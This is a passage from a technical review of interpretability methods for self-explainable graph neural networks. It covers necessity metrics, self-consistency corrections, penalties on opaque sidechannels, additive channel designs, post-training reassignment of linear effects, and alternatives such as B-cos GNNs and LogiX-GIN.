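Another flaw is that three common necessity metrics do not account for the number of irrelevant edges in an explanation, as Azzolin and colleagues proved. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the score on one of these metrics only moved from 18 ± 2 to 21 ± 2. Their own version, which deletes a fixed number of edges from the explanation, fell from 54 ± 4 to 34 ± 2, as it should when an explanation contains so many irrelevant edges.

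The test has to delete the same number of edges from every graph. Suppose an explanation has two edges, of which only one matters, and the budget is 10% of the graph's edges. In a graph with 10 edges, the test deletes one of the two, which is the important one half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both. The explanation is the same, but its necessity score rises because the rest of the graph is larger. Basing the budget on the average graph size in the dataset avoids this.

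### Explanations that change on a second pass

If an explanation is faithful, the model should also select the same edges again when we feed the explanation subgraph back into it. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) links this self-consistency to faithfulness and finds that the changes between the two explanations mostly affect unimportant features. Fine-tuning SE-GNNs based on this link improved explanation quality on several benchmarks.

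Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace the changes to message passing. On the second pass, many neighbouring edges have less weight. This can change the vectors of an edge's end nodes, and therefore the edge's score, even though the model is the same. They hypothesise that training gives some edges a stable high or low score, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings.

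Penalizing explanation size too strongly seems to disturb the important edges as well. In SMGNN on a synthetic motif dataset, the scores of important edges became much more sensitive to their surroundings as the penalty grew. Accuracy was about 95 to 97% under weak penalties but fell to 93% and then to 81% under the two strongest.

To correct the scores, Tai and colleagues lower those that change between passes:

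$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\big),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are an edge's scores on the first and second pass, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 0.5$, an edge that goes from 0.95 to 0.35 ends up at 0.67, while one that goes from 0.90 to 0.85 ends up at 0.88 and moves ahead of it.

In all 16 combinations of four SE-GNNs and four datasets, the corrected scores ranked the expected edges higher, improving AUC by up to 3.9 points. GSAT's AUC rose from 90.7 to 92.2 on a set of molecules with benzene rings. The correction added about 4 to 6% more computation. To deal with redundant edges, Tai and colleagues proposed in 2025 to combine the explanations of five separately trained models, which adds about 400%. This ensemble worked better with the correction than without it.

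These gains measure agreement with the edges that people expect, which does not prove that the model used those edges. Results on a faithfulness metric were mixed. A degenerate explanation can also pass the consistency check. If the model from the earlier example receives only the green node, it counts no red or blue nodes and selects green again. The explanation is consistent even though it omits every node that determined the original answer.

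## Changing the design so that the split is easier to read

Tests on a finished DC-GNN can show that its graph channel makes most of the decisions, but they can't make those decisions readable. Someone still building the model can change how it trains, how it combines the two channels, or whether it has an opaque channel.

### Penalising reliance on the graph channel

When both channels can solve a task, nothing in the joint training of a DC-GNN favours the readable one. Debot and Marra add a term to the loss that does. For each training example, they compute the prediction twice, once normally and once with a constant in place of the opaque channel's output, and penalise the difference. Applied to a DC-GNN, the loss would be

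$$\mathcal{L} + \beta\, D\big(g(G),\ \bar g(G)\big),$$

where $\bar g(G)$ is the prediction with the graph channel replaced, $D$ is a distance between the two predicted probabilities and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model learns the constant together with its other weights.

Suppose the model gives a graph a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.6 with the constant. Both values mean "yes", so the Sidechannel Independence Score counts the answer as unchanged. The penalty still applies to the gap of 0.3. It has to use probabilities because a count of changed answers, like rounded outputs, would give the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the model.

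The extra computation would be small in a DC-GNN. Both predictions use the same channel outputs, so only the combining function has to run twice.

Debot and Marra tested the penalty on two image datasets. CelebA contains 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labelled attributes such as "blond hair". The models had to predict whether a person was labelled male, young or attractive, which the other attributes do not fully determine. In MNIST-Addition, the models add two handwritten digits, so knowing the digits is enough to get the answer.

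The model most similar to a DC-GNN applies one linear layer to the named attributes and the sidechannel outputs. When trained only for accuracy, its best version reached 84.94% on CelebA, but many of its largest weights for "young" belonged to sidechannel outputs that nobody can interpret. With the penalty, the best version reached 84.75%, only 0.19 points lower, and its large weights belonged to attributes such as "gray hair".

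On MNIST-Addition, the result depended on how flexible the readable part was. Models that processed the digits with a neural network reached high accuracy without the sidechannel once the penalty discouraged its use. Models whose readable part was only as flexible as a linear layer were accurate only when they depended completely on the sidechannel, and those that didn't depend on it were very inaccurate.

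Debot and Marra explain this with the example of a label that is positive if exactly one of two features is 1. No weighted sum of the two features gives the right answer in all four cases. A sidechannel can solve the problem by computing "only the first" and "only the second", which a linear layer then adds up. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because it blocks the only accurate solution. It helps to make the readable part more flexible. With rules taken from a decision tree, one model became nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence.

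The rule "exactly two red nodes" is an example of the same problem for a linear channel. On TopoFeature, no model that uses only the counts is enough, so a heavy penalty would keep the DC-GNN from using the cycle. The builder therefore has to try several values of $\beta$ and weigh accuracy against independence. Debot and Marra tried 13 values between 0 and 5.

The penalty could also increase leakage. If the model can't use its graph channel freely, the easiest way to improve accuracy may be to use the linear channel's exact confidence. Debot and Marra avoided this by rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 before the final layer. The annealing in a DC-GNN reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, so a penalised model needs the rounding check described earlier.

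A simpler method than the penalty is to set the whole sidechannel to zero in randomly chosen training batches. On CelebA, this made the model more independent of the sidechannel, but not as much as the penalty did.

All of these experiments used images, and nobody seems to have tested the penalty on a graph classifier. The AIDS dataset would be a good first test because different runs relied on different channels there, and even a weak penalty might make them all rely on the linear one.

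### Adding the two scores

Another option is to replace the combining function with a sum:

$$g(G) = \sigma\big(s_{\text{graph}}(G) + s_{\text{linear}}(G)\big), \qquad s_{\text{linear}}(G) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

The model adds the channels' raw scores and then applies the sigmoid once, so every prediction splits exactly into two contributions. Debot and Marra describe an existing image model with this structure, the hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck model. Azzolin and colleagues tested a linear combination that adds the channels' outputs after the sigmoid, so its poor result on TopoFeature is weak evidence of how this design would perform.

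For example, the linear rule from the first AIDSC1 seed has a weight of −0.29 per node and a bias of 3.64, ignoring its small weights. A molecule with ten atoms gets a linear score of 3.64 − 2.90 = 0.74. If the graph channel adds −1.20, the total is −0.46 and the probability is 0.39. The linear channel alone would have predicted "yes", so the graph channel reversed the prediction. An importance score can't show this, because it is the same for every graph.

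However, as in the additive model described earlier, constants can move between the contributions. Suppose the graph channel's average score over the training data is −1.00, and we move that constant into the linear channel's bias:

| | Linear score | Graph score | Total | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.74 | −1.20 | −0.46 | at most 12 nodes |
| After moving the average | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.46 | at most 9 nodes |

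Both channels now count towards "no", and the rule has changed, although every prediction is the same. It is therefore best to move the average before reading the contributions or the rule.

A sum also handles combined conditions badly. The linear rule of the first TopoFeature seed adds 0.89 per red node to a bias of −1.3. If a graph has a cycle, a graph score between −0.48 and 0.41 puts the threshold at two red nodes, as intended. If it has no cycle, the total has to be negative however many red nodes there are. A graph with 80 red nodes has a linear score of 69.9, so its graph score would have to be below −69.9. A model that learned a score of −70 for "no cycle" would wrongly classify a graph with 81 red nodes as positive.

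Limiting the linear score to between 0 and 1 before adding it removes this problem, because a sum such as the earlier $2A + 2B - 3$ can then express "both". The contributions are still misleading, because a cycle adds 2 to the sum for every graph that contains one, even if the graph has no red nodes and the cycle doesn't affect the answer.

An additive model might still reach 100% accuracy on TopoFeature, because the graph channel can check both conditions itself. The split would then no longer separate the red nodes from the cycle.

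### Deciding which channel gets the shared effects

A sum leaves open which channel learns an effect that both can express. The simplest way to settle this is to train the linear channel first, freeze it, and then train the graph channel to correct its errors. If the linear channel is a logistic regression without a penalty, its errors at the end of training satisfy

$$\sum_G (y_G - p_G)\, x_i(G) = 0$$

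for every feature $i$, where $y_G$ is the correct label (0 or 1), $p_G$ the predicted probability and $x_i(G)$ the feature total. No further linear effect of the totals could reduce the training error, so the graph channel gains nothing by learning one on its own. Weight decay or an L1 penalty weakens this guarantee, because it makes the linear weights too small and leaves part of the effect for the graph channel.

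Training the linear channel first doesn't limit how much the graph channel adds later. Debot and Marra tried a related method on CelebA, in which the readable part had to predict the label by itself while the sidechannel learned to add to that prediction. This made the predictions only slightly more independent of the sidechannel.

Statisticians who combine linear models with neural networks usually remove the linear effects from the network explicitly. In *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020) do this during training with a step called orthogonalisation. They tested it on 20 simulated datasets for each of several types of outcome, with ten features that had both linear and curved effects. The network received all ten features but did not learn these effects in place of the readable part, which recovered the curves well except when the noise was extreme.

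Rügamer later found that this step can interfere with training. If a batch contains fewer examples than the linear part has features, it can remove the network's entire contribution. That would be a serious problem for Graph-SST2, since word embeddings often have hundreds of entries. Rügamer therefore proposes training the model without constraints and moving the linear effects afterwards. Let $u$ be the list of the network's scores for all training graphs, and $X$ a table with one row of feature totals per graph and a column of ones for the bias. The method fits a linear regression of $u$ on $X$ and moves the result:

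$$\alpha = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top u, \qquad \tilde w = w + \alpha, \qquad \tilde u = u - X\alpha.$$

The linear weights $w$ (including the bias) gain exactly what the network's scores lose, so no prediction changes. The table shows this for four graphs, with the number of nodes as the only feature and an original linear weight of 0.4:

| Nodes | Linear before | Network before | Linear after | Network after | Total |
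|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 | −0.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 7.6 |

The regression finds a slope of 1.6 per node in the network's scores, and moving this slope into the linear part raises the linear weight from 0.4 to 2.0. Before the change, the network seems to account for most of the variation in the scores. Afterwards, the two parts are uncorrelated, so the total variance is the sum of 5.0 from the linear part and 0.3 from the network, and the linear part accounts for 94% of it. Rügamer proposes importance measures of this kind, which would be easier to interpret than a score based on the size of the combining function's weights.

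On four of the six ordinary tabular datasets in Rügamer's tests, moving the effects after training was clearly better than orthogonalisation during training. On one of these, Airfoil, its lowest mean squared error was 6, compared with 113 for orthogonalisation. The two methods were about equally good on the other two datasets.

The method makes the linear effects unique, provided there are more graphs than features and no feature total is a combination of the others. AIDSC1 violates the second condition, because its node count equals the sum of its atom counts. Even when both conditions hold, the result needs careful interpretation:

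- **The network can still use the counts.** In the table, its remaining scores could be a curved function of the number of nodes. A large network contribution therefore doesn't prove that the edges matter.
- **The linear part gets the credit for everything correlated with its features.** Suppose the true score is 2 for molecules with a ring and 0 for all others. Half of the molecules have a ring, and these contain three more carbon atoms on average. If the carbon count has a variance of 3, the regression gives each carbon atom a weight of $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 0.25 / 3 = 0.5$, although carbon has no effect of its own.
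- **The rule may become longer.** The regression usually changes every weight, including those that an L1 penalty had reduced to zero.

Training the linear channel first has the same problem with correlated features. It could also destroy the useful rule on TopoFeature. If only half of the graphs with at least two red nodes contain a cycle, a linear channel trained to predict the label by itself can't make a confident prediction for any of them. Joint training avoids this by letting the channels specialise.

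Moving effects from one channel to the other after training also requires the additive design. The current DC-GNN passes both channels' outputs through a sigmoid and a small neural network, so moving an effect would change its predictions.

### Models without an opaque channel

If a single model is readable enough, the question of how two channels share the work disappears. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, replace the usual layers of a GNN with ones that compute

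$$f(x) = |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}\; \hat w \cdot x,$$

where $\hat w$ is a weight vector of length 1 and $\cos(x, \hat w)$ measures how closely the input points in the same direction. The setting $B$ controls how strongly a poor match reduces the output. With $B = 1$, the layer is linear.

Suppose $x$ contains the numbers of red and blue nodes, both entries of $\hat w$ are 0.71, and $B = 2$. For three red and four blue nodes, the cosine is 0.99 and each node has an effective weight of 0.7. The red nodes contribute 2.1 and the blue nodes 2.8, and these contributions add up exactly to the output of 4.9. For five red nodes and no blue ones, the cosine falls to 0.71 and the effective weight to 0.5, so the output is 2.5.

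A network of such layers keeps this property if it sums over neighbours. Every prediction then splits exactly into contributions from each feature of each node. But the effective weights depend on the graph, as the example shows, so the model has no single rule like "at most 12 nodes".

The effect on accuracy varied. The F1 score was lower than an ordinary GIN's on NCI1, a set of compounds tested against lung cancer cells (0.72 versus 0.80), and on mol-hiv (0.73 versus 0.79), but higher on MNIST75sp (0.93 versus 0.86). In a second comparison in the same paper, the GIN scored about 0.90 on MNIST75sp, so the gain there may be only half as large.

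Groß and colleagues also measured the overlap between the highlighted nodes and the nodes that should matter, dividing the number of nodes in both sets by the number in at least one. On a molecule task with known answers, the overlap was 0.96 for the B-cos GNN and 0.48 for GSAT. They could not reproduce GSAT's published accuracy on every dataset, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to it. Their method doesn't yet assign contributions to edges and covers only classification.

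*On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet, 2025) presents LogiX-GIN, which aims to explain predictions with rules instead of contributions. It builds its layers on TELL, the layer with non-negative weights whose rules can be read directly. Ragno and colleagues report competitive accuracy on several graph tasks. Palumbo, Ragno and colleagues (2026), who extend the model, say that LogiX-GIN's rules can't use edge features, can only describe properties of single nodes, and cover only one neighbourhood size.

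Extracting rules from LogiX-GIN also takes work. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) reproduced the model on BBBP and matched its reported accuracy with two layers. With five layers, which the original paper suggests may work better, extraction took more than ten hours on a fast graphics card. The extracted patterns included six-carbon rings and nitrogen–carbon–carbon chains, but also empty graphs and disconnected atoms, which had to be removed by hand.

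Additive graph networks restrict the model more strongly. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models*, describe a family of models that give each feature its own small neural network. In their version for classifying nodes, the score of node $i$ for a given neighbourhood is

$$z_i = \sum_k w_k \sum_j a_{ij}\, f_k(x_{jk}),$$

where $x_{jk}$ is feature $k$ of neighbour $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight of that neighbour. Because each function $f_k$ receives only one number, we can plot it as a curve and see the effect of every possible value.

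With this restriction, the curves can't express combinations of features, such as charged carbon atoms, unless someone adds a feature for each combination. In this version, another neural network computes the neighbour weights $a_{ij}$ from the node representations, so we can read the weights but not how that network computes them. Feng and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of leading models, but for predictions about nodes and groups of nodes, not whole graphs.

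### Comparing the options

Adding the penalty is the smallest change to an existing DC-GNN, and it works with any combining function. For a task without strong interactions, a builder who wants exact contributions could combine the channels with a sum and move the linear effects after training.

| Design | What becomes easier to read | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the graph channel | More predictions follow from the linear rule | Lower accuracy if the linear channel can't express the task | Image models |
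| Sum of raw scores | Two exact contributions per prediction | Hides combined conditions such as AND | No test on a DC-GNN |
| Linear channel trained first | Linear weights no longer depend on the graph channel | Weights may reflect correlated structure; can lose the rule on TopoFeature | Small benefit from a related method on images |
| Linear effects moved after training | A unique linear part with unchanged predictions | Requires a sum; the rule may become longer | Tabular data |
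| B-cos GNN | Exact contribution of each node feature | No general rule; F1 lower by 0.06 to 0.08 on two molecule datasets | Graph and node classification |
| LogiX-GIN | Logical rules | Slow extraction and manual filtering; no edge features | Several graph tasks |
| Additive graph network | One curve per feature | No combinations of features | Predictions about nodes and groups of nodes |
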